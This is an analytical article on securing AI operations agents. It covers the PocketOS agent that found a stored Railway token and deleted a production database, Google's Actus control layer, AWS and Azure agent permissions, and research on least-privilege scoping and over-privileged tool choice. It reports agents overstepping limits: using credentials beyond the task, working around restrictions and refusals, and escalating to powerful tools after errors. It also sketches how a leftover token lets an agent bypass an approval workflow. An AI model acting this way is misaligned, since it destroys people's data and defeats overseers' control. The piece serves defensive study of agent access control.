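Railway replied in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the API had treated the agent's authenticated request like one from a deployment script. He also accepted some of the blame. In his view, a token with the right scope existed, but Railway's process for creating tokens did not make that choice obvious and made it easiest to create one with too much access.

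Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly wrong about the tokens. Crane could have limited his token to one environment, contrary to what he wrote. But the token only needed to manage domains, and Railway offered no scope limited to that, so Abdelwahab's "right scope" did not exist. Railway also had reason to know that customers found it difficult to choose permissions. In January, when it launched a login system for outside applications, Railway (2026) described users creating tokens by hand and hoping they had set the permissions correctly.

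Crane says less about PocketOS's part in the accident. The company left a working token where an agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. That is believable, and it shows a practical problem with unclear scopes, because people decide how carefully to guard a credential by what they think it can do. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part by the time Railway recovered the data.

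Another customer had lost production data through the same API command 11 days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reports that on 13 April, two volumes attached at the same location were preventing a database from starting, and the customer deleted the wrong one. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes deleted through Railway's web dashboard.

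So Railway's staff knew about this difference before the PocketOS deletion. The earlier customer meant to delete a production volume and had a fair reason to do it, so a domain-only token would have got in the way of the repair. That customer needed a way to undo the mistake.

### What Railway changed, and what it has not

Railway extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions made through the API and announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's command had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

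Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That would have prevented the deletion. It would also have stopped every legitimate script that deletes volumes with nobody present, whereas a recovery period lets those scripts keep working. Abdelwahab points out that deployment scripts rely on the API acting on a valid request.

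As with Atlassian's planned delay, a mistaken deletion still interrupts service. Somebody also has to notice it within 48 hours. Crane noticed within minutes, so PocketOS would have been in time, but a company that lost a rarely used database on a Friday afternoon might not notice until Monday, after the recovery period had ended on Sunday afternoon. The recovery period also doesn't cover wiped volumes, only deleted ones, as a customer who had accidentally replaced a production volume learned in May from a reply in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026) thread.

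For agents, Railway recommends its MCP server. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. The agent works with a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools, and the user doesn't have to store a token on disk. The server existed before the accident, and Crane complained that Railway had promoted it the day before.

Abdelwahab overstates the protection in claiming that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The agent at PocketOS sent its command straight to Railway's API with a token from a file, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if it also had a shell and a stored token. AWS's rule for marked calls also wouldn't stop an agent from bypassing the server this way.

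Abdelwahab promised only to revisit the design of token scopes so that users could see how much access each token gives. As of December 2026, Railway still listed the same account, workspace and environment tokens, with none limited to reading or to domains. Customers had been asking for read-only tokens since before the accident. One asked again in August, in dimau's thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, wanting to let an agent work with production safely. The accepted answer was that Railway had no such token. It suggested the MCP server and written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, a kind of protection that had failed at PocketOS.

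The access groups that Railway announced that month in *Changelog #0303* (2026) limit which projects people can reach, but not which operations a token allows. They are available only on certain larger contracts.

Railway's login system for outside applications comes closer to what customers wanted. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, an application can request a viewer role, and the user picks the projects it applies to. A developer who builds such an application for an agent can therefore give the agent something close to read-only access. But there is no scope for domains alone, and users choose whole projects, so an agent with permission to change a project's staging environment may get access to production too. An application can also ask to renew its access without the user signing in again, so the access may last for months even though each token is short-lived.

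A clumsier workaround is for a company to add a second user with a limited role and create the agent's token from that account. A token inherits the access of the user who creates it, according to a reply in mariocodesforfun's *API Token Read Only Access* thread. The agent would then have only the limited user's permissions, provided it could not find a token with broader access.

### Why stored credentials come before approval

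That condition also matters for just-in-time elevation. Suppose the online shop gives its agent an account that can only read logs, and requires it to ask a colleague for any further access. The agent asks to restart the orders database, and the colleague refuses because customers are still placing orders. If a configuration file contains an old administrator token, the agent can use it to restart the database anyway. The colleague never finds out, the PAM system has no record of an elevation, and the database logs may show only the name of whoever created the token.

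A person could do this too, but would usually know that using someone else's token after a refusal was wrong, and might lose their job over it. People also tend to stop and think when they hit an unexpected error, and the argument about the 2012 AWS deletion relied partly on that tendency. An agent may treat the error as another problem to solve. The PocketOS incident began with mismatched credentials. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that, in the cases it examined, Anthropic's models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact.

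A request workflow therefore constrains an agent only if the agent cannot reach another usable credential. Before introducing such a workflow, a company has to find the credentials stored on developers' computers, in code repositories and anywhere else the agent can read. It also has to check with each provider what those credentials allow, because a token can permit more than its intended use, as Crane's did without his knowledge.

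The company has to revoke the token at the provider, because deleting the file leaves any other copy of the token working. Revoking it breaks any program that depends on it. If PocketOS had revoked its domain token without warning, whatever managed its domains would have stopped working. A common reason old tokens survive is that nobody is sure what will fail without them.

Some credentials have to stay, such as the one a live service uses to reach its database. The company can keep these on machines the agent cannot read, or run the agent on a separate machine that holds none of the developer's files. Isolation is probably more reliable than searching for stored tokens and removing them. If a search finds 49 of 50 tokens and the one it missed can delete the production database, the agent can still delete the database without asking anyone. A missed token would also let the agent bypass permissions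 computed for each task, however precisely they fit the task.

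## Operations agents with identities of their own at Google and other cloud providers

The PocketOS agent caused damage because it could reach a credential that belonged to a person. Google's rules for agents in production start by forbidding such access. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how Google uses AI in site reliability engineering, says that agents must not work with their developers' standing credentials, because a single mistaken prompt could then bring down Google's services worldwide. Devineni's *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint* gives the paper's publication date as 28 May 2026.

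Each agent must have an identity that software can distinguish from any person's, and it receives access only on demand, with the permissions it needs. A companion post by Malesevic and Heiser, also called *AI in SRE*, adds that agents must meet the same security requirements as people.

Besides making the logs clearer, a separate identity lets Google reserve some actions, such as approvals, for people. If an agent used an engineer's account, a system that required a person's approval could not distinguish the engineer's approval from the agent's.

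"On demand" seems to apply to changing production, not to reading from it. Malesevic and Heiser say that AI systems need continuous access to production data to make correct decisions, which amounts to standing read access. This division is sensible for preventing accidents, since reading a log rarely breaks anything and an agent has to read logs to diagnose a fault.

### One repair, from alert to result

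AI Operator is the agent Google built to respond first to production alerts. Suppose servers start returning errors in one cell, a large group of machines that Google manages as a unit. AI Operator tests several explanations in parallel by reading logs and checking the state of production, guided by examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents. It concludes that the cell is faulty and proposes draining it, which means removing it from the load balancer so its traffic goes to other cells.

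AI Operator sends the proposal to a separate control layer instead of draining the cell itself. The paper calls this layer both Actus and the Actuation Agent, and describes its safety limits as deterministic, so they don't depend on a language model's judgment. Actus gives agents a curated list of tools for repairs such as draining traffic or adding capacity. It turns AI Operator's proposal into a concrete plan by filling in the missing details.

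Before executing the plan, Actus does a dry run, which predicts the result without changing anything. It also checks that the action targets an open incident and that it doesn't conflict with other actions in progress. The last check matters if, for example, three cells each run at 60% of their capacity and two agents request to drain different cells at the same moment. Each dry run looks safe because draining one cell would leave the other two at 90%, but together the drains would send the last cell 180% of its capacity.

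If the plan passes, Actus either executes it or sends it to a person for approval, depending on how much autonomy the agent has for that kind of repair. Actus should reject a drain if the other cells lack the capacity for it, even if a person requested the drain. The same checks apply when engineers use Google's AI command-line tool to have a Gemini model investigate or repair something.

After the drain, Actus keeps checking whether it succeeded, and AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If the alert persists, AI Operator investigates again and proposes a different repair. If it can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer with a record of what it has tried.

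Engineers can also use what Google calls a red button to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval.

This design moves powerful permissions from the agent to Actus, much as Google moved them from engineers to the pipeline by requiring production changes to go through software. A bug in Actus could therefore affect every agent's repairs, but engineers can test a fixed set of rules much more thoroughly than they can test everything a model might decide to do.

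### When the agent may act without approval

Google ranks autonomy from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where an agent manages a whole incident, including problems that no playbook covers. Levels 2 and 3 matter most for access. At level 2, an agent can investigate a fault, but a person must approve its plan before it carries out a repair. At level 3, the agent acts alone on specific, well-defined cases. AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents.

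To reach level 3 for a kind of repair, an agent has to consistently match the repairs that engineers made in past incidents. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A repair counts as correct only if it is exact, so "roll back" is wrong unless the agent names the right program and version. The correct answers for the test come partly from on-call engineers. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the system suggests a record of what fixed it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This saves work, but an engineer who accepts a wrong suggestion without reading it puts a wrong answer into the test.

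Google has not published the success rate it requires, but arithmetic shows why it would limit level 3 to minor incidents. An agent that gets 1% of repairs wrong has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 test incidents right in a row. If it passed the test and then handled 100 incidents a day, it would make about one wrong repair a day. That may be acceptable if the mistake is restarting one small program unnecessarily, but not if it is draining a busy cell.

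Draining a cell might do no harm at night but overload its neighbours at peak hours, so Actus assesses the risk of each level 3 request when it arrives. The assessment covers releases under way, other incidents, the time of day and other factors. If the risk score is too high, or production is behaving abnormally, Actus downgrades the request to level 2 and holds the plan for an engineer to approve.

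Downgrading uses people's attention well by sending them the requests where their judgment is most likely to matter. This should also reduce approval fatigue, and reviewers can see a specific plan and its predicted effects. But if Actus wrongly scores a repair as low-risk, nobody reviews it. A large outage could also make production look abnormal in many places at once, and engineers would then get many downgraded requests when they are busiest.

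The engineer also has to know enough to recognise a bad plan. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual repair skills that don't scale, and want engineers to design the agents' limits instead. But Actus is most likely to request an engineer's decision during an emergency, when someone who has not repaired a service by hand for two years may find it hard to judge an unusual repair.

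### A justification that software can verify

An agent could write a convincing justification for every request, so Actus instead checks whether the action targets an open incident, much as Microsoft's customer support tools require an open case. Software can make this check equally carefully no matter how many requests arrive in a day.

This check would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Nobody had reported a fault in the production database, so there would have been no open incident to cite.

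An open incident does not prove that the agent has diagnosed the fault correctly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a case in which AI Operator identified the wrong cause and failed to fix the problem. Because the incident was real, a repair based on that diagnosis could have passed the check. A second model later criticised AI Operator's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. This came too late for that incident but may help with future ones.

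An open incident also doesn't show that the repair is proportionate. If the online shop's orders database is slow, the same incident would justify either restarting it or rebuilding it from scratch. The Amazon S3 and GitLab operators in 2017 were both working on real faults, so they would have passed a check for an open incident too. Google has to rely on the dry run, the capacity checks and the curated list of tools to catch mistakes like theirs.

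The check is also weaker if an agent can open incidents itself, because it could then create its own justification. The white paper doesn't specify who or what may open one. Even if agents can't, a false alarm could lead someone to open an incident, and an unnecessary repair would then appear justified.

### How AWS and Azure agents get access

AWS and Microsoft sell operations agents that work on customers' systems. AWS Ops Agent (formerly AWS DevOps Agent) and Azure SRE Agent both have their own access for investigating faults, but they differ in how they get permission to fix them.

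| | AI Operator (Google) | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it changes production | Through Actus | With temporary credentials for one approved operation | With its own role, or with permissions borrowed from an administrator |
| Changes it can make without approval | Repairs for minor incidents, if Actus finds the risk acceptable | None to AWS resources | Any that its role allows, in Autonomous mode |
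| Operations available | A curated list of repair tools | A list that AWS maintains | Any Azure command that its permissions allow |

In June 2026, AWS wrote that its agent could not change customers' resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. That changed on 25 August, according to AWS's *What's new*, when AWS introduced "directed actions". Customers must switch on any that make changes. The agent then proposes an exact operation, the resource it would affect and the steps for undoing it. AWS says nothing runs until a person approves.

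Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature three days after its release and explained how its permissions work. The customer gives the agent a role that sets the limit on what it can do. AWS's ready-made policy for this role allows every action on every resource except in nine services, most of which manage accounts, identities and credentials. But the agent never works with the whole role, because AWS issues temporary credentials for each operation a person approves, and these cover only that operation and the resources it affects.

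AWS can make the scope this narrow because the agent investigates with read access and gets permission for each change only after it has decided what to change. Nobody has to predict at the start of an investigation which permissions the repair will need, but a person has to approve every change.

The agent also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and a person approves. It won't delete resources, change the permission boundaries that limit it, or pass a role to another service, which could indirectly extend what it can do. An agent under these rules could not have made the deletion that the Financial Times attributed to Kiro, but it could still cause an outage by other means, such as misrouting network traffic.

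In Takayama's test, the agent also had too little access to make one repair. He removed a firewall rule that let an application reach its database, and the agent produced a plan to restore it. The role allowed that operation, but AWS's list of supported operations did not include it, so the agent couldn't make the repair. In a second test, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama clicked a button, and the agent added the route and restored the application. Both faults were staged and had known solutions, so the tests show that the process works but not how often the agent would repair a real fault correctly.

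AWS's logs attribute each approval and action to the approver. By 2 December, AWS's *Document history* also listed instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back changes. Running the plan in stages lets the approver see the result of one stage before starting the next.

Azure SRE Agent has standing access to the systems it operates. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that each agent gets its own identity and that the customer chooses between two levels of access. A Privileged agent can change resources of the types it manages. A Reader agent is mainly for diagnosis but, despite its name, can also close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole Azure subscription.

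If the agent lacks a permission, it can ask an administrator to let it act with their credentials, as Kiro did with the engineer's, but only for a limited time. In a long investigation, the agent reuses this access for every operation in the task, so an administrator who agrees because of one command may also be allowing later commands they haven't seen.

A separate setting controls whether the agent needs approval before using its own permissions. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a Review mode, in which an administrator approves each change to Azure, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and then reports what it did. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous. If a customer gives the agent Privileged access and accepts that default, the agent can change production without anyone's approval.

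The agent's role matters because, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can run any Azure command its permissions allow. Customers can add rules that block particular commands, but according to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, an administrator's custom check can override even a rule that blocks a command everywhere. Azure logs each override.

In an August 2026 engineering article, Microsoft argued for autonomy on the grounds that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. It advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous for the kinds of action they consistently approve. This resembles Google's move from level 2 to level 3, but the evidence is weaker. Google compares the agent's repairs with what fixed past incidents, whereas an administrator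 may have approved a run of proposals without reading them.

### Results on diagnosis but not on access

Apart from Takayama's test, these accounts come from the companies that built the agents, and the results those companies have published are mostly about finding faults. In a controlled comparison at Google, showing engineers an AI-generated explanation of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10%. Google's AI-generated investigation dashboards cut that time by about 44% for the incidents they support. AWS's product page quotes a university that resolved a disruption in 28 minutes, instead of an estimated two hours, after the agent found the cause. In all three cases the AI helped with the investigation, which doesn't require permission to change production.

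Google says AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but not how many it repaired correctly or made worse. It also doesn't say how many requests Actus refuses or downgrades, or how often engineers reject the downgraded ones. AWS and Microsoft have not published rejection rates for their agents either. None of the three has reported how much of an agent's access goes unused, the measurement that revealed so much excess access among people and ordinary software. AWS and Microsoft customers could collect some of these figures from their own logs, but only Google can do so for Actus.

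## Experiments on giving an agent only the permissions its task needs

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. Its user's token gives it about 40 tools and works on every repository the user can reach, which is 50 in their example. If all 40 tools worked on every repository, the assistant would have 2,000 combinations of tool and repository for a task that needs two.

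GitHub can already issue a credential that fits this task much more closely, such as an app token that covers only named repositories and permissions and expires after an hour. But the assistant's next task may need different access, and a person is unlikely to issue a new token each time. Researchers have therefore tested whether software can work out the right permissions for each task.

### Predicting permissions from a task description

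Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a classifier that reads a task before the agent starts and predicts which permissions the task will need. The test used 600 office tasks, written by a language model and set in six departments of a fictional company. Noyan introduced this dataset in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Each task is labeled with the minimum permissions it requires, out of 15 that include reading a database, sending email outside the company and making web requests. The labels matched an independent expert check almost perfectly.

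The system limits access in two steps. A role limit first removes the permissions that the agent's department should never have. The classifier then removes those that the task doesn't seem to need. The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. It gives each permission a confidence score, and a riskier permission needs a higher score before the system grants it.

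To measure the result, Noyan sorted the 15 permissions into three risk tiers and gave each permission 3 points in the highest tier, 2 in the middle and 1 in the lowest. The highest tier has four permissions, the middle has eight and the lowest has three, so an agent with all 15 holds (4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31 points. If a task needs one permission from the highest tier and one from the middle, a system that grants only those two leaves the agent with 5 points and removes 26 of the 31, or 84%.

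Over the 100 test tasks, the role limit alone removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9%. Adding the classifier raised the average to 26.15 points, or 84.4%. Counted without weights, the role limit left an agent with about 11 of the 15 permissions, and the role limit and classifier together left it with between 2 and 3.

Measuring from the full 31 points overstates the system's benefit, because few companies would give an agent every permission on the list. The role limit is a more realistic baseline because most companies already have roles. The classifier removed 78% of the points that remained after the role limit, which is still a large reduction. The role limit removed the fewest points for the engineering and security departments, whose roles kept 26 of the 31. Agents in those departments would also be the most likely to work on production.

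### Tasks that lost a permission they needed

Noyan's score counts every permission the system removes, including those the task needs. If the system in the example wrongly withheld the highest-tier permission, its score would rise from 84% to 94% (29 of 31 points), but the agent could no longer do the task. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The score therefore means little without the share of tasks that lost a needed permission.

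| Limits applied | Risk-weighted access removed | Test tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limit alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Adding the role limit to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, but only because it removed permissions that two of the tasks needed. The score was also close to its maximum. The classifier alone left an average of 4.89 points per task, of which only 0.53 were unneeded. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.36 points on average, so even a perfect system could have removed at most about 86%.

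Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the system to enforce access in a real company. The system's precision had to be at least 0.90, and it could deny a needed permission only in fewer than 10% of tasks. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions. The recommended setting reached a precision of 0.915 but denied a needed permission in 21% of tasks. Because the test had only 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, but even 14% is above the 10% limit.

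Changing the required confidence scores mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The loosest setting cut the under-grant rate to 16% but gave 41% of tasks at least one unneeded permission. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, with six examples and no special training. It under-granted 11% of tasks and over-granted 42%, compared with 21% and 23% for the trained classifier at the same setting. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes another study in which leading models both omitted needed permissions and granted unused or sensitive ones, so making such a model stricter or more lenient would not fix both errors.

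Some of the errors have simpler remedies. Three of the 15 permissions caused 58% of the over-grants, and Noyan blames permissions that are too broad, such as one that allows reading both harmless and sensitive data in a database. Splitting that permission would let the system grant access to only the harmless data. The under-grant rate fell from 21% to 18% when a fixed rule replaced the classifier for decisions about external email. But the under-grants were spread almost evenly across twelve permissions, so a few more rules of this kind would not bring the rate below 10%.

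Fixed rules can also make under-grants worse. Noyan wrote three rules that forbid risky combinations of permissions, including one that removes web requests from any agent that can also read uploaded files. The rules made no difference while the classifier was working. When they were applied to the department roles alone, as a company might do if the classifier were unavailable, they blocked 28 of the data and analytics department's 90 tasks. All 28 needed web requests and none needed uploaded files, but the department's role allowed both, so the rule removed web requests.

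When the system withholds a needed permission, the task either fails or waits for a person to grant it. If this happened on 23% of tasks, an agent that did 200 tasks a day would be interrupted 46 times a day. A company might accept that for an agent it rarely uses, but the interruptions would undo much of the benefit of a busy one.

### How agents use access they do not need

An unneeded permission can cause an accident only if the agent uses it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use such permissions in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six tools, any one of which could complete the task. Three were ordinary tools, and three had more power than the task required. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the user's whole workspace,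 including email and files.

At first, the ordinary tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent could retry the same tool, try another ordinary one, switch to a powerful one or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try. Six of the 11 agents did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The table gives the rates for six of the 11, with a separate column for scenarios about cloud services and other infrastructure.

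| Model | All 544 scenarios | Infrastructure scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 64.3% |

Only 56 scenarios concern infrastructure, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 7.1% represents four of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents treat powerful operations as a legitimate response when infrastructure fails. But the difference may be smaller than the table shows. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports average rates of 30% for infrastructure and 27% overall across eight models on the same scenarios.

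Errors affected the choice of tool much more than the subject of the task did. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. When Parkinson and colleagues let every tool work the first time, two of the smaller models used a powerful one in 8% and 6% of scenarios, compared with 57% and 63% with the errors. This is worrying for production, because an agent repairing a broken system will meet errors constantly. The agent that found the PocketOS token was also reacting to an error.

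Ordinary safety training did not reliably stop models from choosing over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is understandable, since the requests in these scenarios are harmless and only the choice of tool is excessive. Training aimed directly at the choice of tool worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

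Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added a label to each tool's description stating whether the tool could read, write or administer, with a privilege rating from 1 to 10. The labels reduced how often agents chose tools with more privilege than they needed by up to 19.3 percentage points. With most models, though, agents still turned to a powerful tool after trying each ordinary one once, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have succeeded.

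Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry before escalating. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. This was the combination's best result among models that often used more privilege than they needed, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the opposite weakness. It hardly ever chose a powerful tool too early, but without labels or the instruction it completed only about 20% of the scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping there is safe, and often what an operator would want, but it leaves a fault unrepaired when a second attempt would have fixed it.

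Newer models may choose better, but a company can't count on it. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels should supplement enforced limits instead of replacing them.

### Permissions that change as the agent works

Noyan's classifier makes its decision once, before the agent has learned anything. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises an agent's permissions after each step. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". At first the agent needs only to find that email, so Progent allows it only to search for that sender and subject. The email's instructions are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs to read other emails and post to Slack, which nobody could have worked out from the original request.

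A language model writes Progent's first set of rules and proposes changes whenever the agent gets relevant new information. A separate program, called a solver, then checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. The language model can therefore remove permissions by itself but not add them. This is sensible because a mistaken removal only interrupts the task, while a mistaken addition could let the agent do damage.

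Progent's rules cover the details of a command as well as the tool that runs it. Once the agent in the example has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the rule so that the agent can send messages only to that name. The online shop could use the same kind of rule to let an agent restart only the database named "orders". The rule would stop an agent that picked the wrong target, as GitLab's engineer did in 2017, provided the rule named the right one.

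Shi and colleagues mainly tested Progent against attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. On AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while agents did their tasks about as well as before. Another result is more useful for preventing accidents: only 6% of rule changes added permissions and so needed approval. That suggests few interruptions, but the 6% is a share of changes, not tasks, so a long task that involved 20 changes would need slightly more than one approval on average.

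*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of permissions instead of asking a language model to choose it. It arranges the scopes a service already offers in a hierarchy, in which a scope sits above any other whose operations it includes. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it intends to perform. MiniScope then finds the set of scopes that covers them all with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of operations it allows. The user can approve the result once, for the current session or permanently.

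Calculating the smallest set of scopes is hard because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, an agent can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations through more than one branch of the hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately may not give the smallest set overall. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose, commercial models found the best set 70–83% of the time and open ones 20–34%. If the agent's plan is known, calculating the set is better than asking a model to choose it, and the calculation added no more than 7% to the running time.

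MiniScope also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. It checks each operation and forwards the permitted ones to the service with the real credential attached. An agent that worked only through MiniScope would have no token to reuse for something else.

The smallest sufficient set of scopes can still be too broad, because MiniScope can only choose from those a service offers. It also compares scopes by counting the operations they allow, which can be misleading. Suppose one scope allows an agent to read a calendar and delete it, while another allows ten kinds of reading. For a task that only reads the calendar, MiniScope would choose the first because it allows fewer operations, although the second is much safer. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different measure, which would solve this. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and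 colleagues do not discuss whether a task has only one best set. Two sets may each be enough for a task without either containing the other, and somebody then has to decide which is less dangerous.

Users would also have to approve many requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user.

Other systems differ in when they set the limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews approaches including PAuth, which derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. On that principle, a request to restart the orders database would permit that restart and little else. This suits requests that name an action, but a request to find out why the shop is slow gives such a system little basis for choosing permissions.

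AgenTRIM filters the agent's tools at each step, according to Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues. This can also remove permissions that the agent needed earlier but no longer needs, which *CreepScope* (2026) measures separately from permissions it never needed. For example, an agent that has to stop a service to repair it should no longer be able to stop it while writing up the incident. Predicting the necessary permissions once at the start can't remove this one partway through, because the task does require it.

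*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a suspicious action was necessary by rerunning the task without it. If the task still succeeds, the action was unnecessary. The paper studies skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. One skill analyses a code repository, collects details about the user's computer and sends a report to an outside address. All of this is appropriate if the user asked for it, but not if the user only wanted a local summary of recent changes.

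Wu and colleagues found that nearly 10% of published skills (6,590 of 68,312) contained actions that were unnecessary or that the user had not authorised. SkillScope then rewrites these skills so that they perform such actions only when the task calls for them. In tests, this removed 88.56% of the over-privileged actions, and every legitimate task still succeeded. No other experiment here reduced over-grants so much without causing any under-grants. But the method relies on rerunning tasks in advance, which is much less practical for an outage that happens once than for a package that thousands of people may install.

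### From office tasks to production repairs

A production alert usually describes only what has gone wrong, whereas an office task usually specifies what the agent should do. Suppose the shop's agent receives an alert that customers can't place orders. It may need to restart a frozen database, enlarge a full disk or undo a faulty software release, and it can't know which until it has read the logs. A classifier given only the alert would have to grant all three permissions or guess. Better training would not help, because the alert does not contain the information needed to choose. In Takayama's tests of the AWS agent, for example, one broken application needed a new firewall rule and the other a new network route.

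Some of the permissions an agent needs for office work also become clear only after it starts. When Shi and colleagues fixed Progent's rules at the start of each task, agents completed fewer tasks than when the rules could expand. A repair would probably need more of these expansions than an office task. Suppose a repair has three stages that each need new permissions, and a system gets the permissions right at each stage 79% of the time, as Noyan's classifier did for whole tasks. If the errors are independent, only about half of such repairs (0.79³) would finish without the agent lacking a permission.

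Production systems also have many more permissions to choose from. Noyan's classifier chose among 15, while Microsoft counted 51,000 on the main cloud platforms. The classifier made most of its mistakes on permissions that were rare in its training data, and emergency permissions are rarely used. A company might have hundreds of examples of an agent reading a database but only one or two of it switching to a backup.

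Both kinds of error also do more harm in production. Granting too little access in an office may delay a report, but during an outage it keeps customers waiting, as it did when Cloudflare's on-call engineer had to find a team with deeper access. Granting too much could let the agent delete the company's main database. Noyan's weights treat the most dangerous permissions as only three times as serious as the least dangerous, but in production the difference is far larger. A system could remove 28 of the 31 points and score 90% while leaving the agent with the one permission that can destroy the business.

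A company therefore can't use these office results to predict how well task-based permissions would work for repairs. A useful test would break a copy of a production system in realistic ways, then record how often agents repaired it, how long they took, how many permissions they needed but lacked, and how many they had but didn't need. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a framework that does part of this for coding agents. It uses the operating system to restrict an agent's network, file and administrator access, then measures how the agent's success and costs change.

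Granting permissions in stages carries over best. Progent does this with the to-do list, and AWS does it by giving its agent credentials for a single operation. By the time it receives them, the agent has named the operation and its target, so software can match the permission to them exactly.

A permission can exactly match an agent's planned repair even when the repair is a mistake. If the agent wrongly decides to delete the orders database, the smallest permission that covers its plan is permission to delete that database. MiniScope would calculate this permission correctly, and Progent would classify it as an expansion and send it for approval. An agent that starts with read-only access needs an expansion for every change it makes to production, so the approver would have to judge every repair, whereas only 6% of rule changes needed approval in Progent's tests.

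## Experiments on people approving an agent's requests

If an agent has to ask before every change it makes to production, its approver may receive hundreds of requests a day. Several experiments in 2026 measured how well people judge an agent's requests. Most of this evidence concerns single actions, such as running a command or sending a file. In just-in-time elevation, the approver grants broader access, a role that the agent can use for an hour on commands nobody has seen yet. The experiments therefore show how people respond to repeated requests, but are only indirect evidence of how well they would judge a grant of access.

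### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading.

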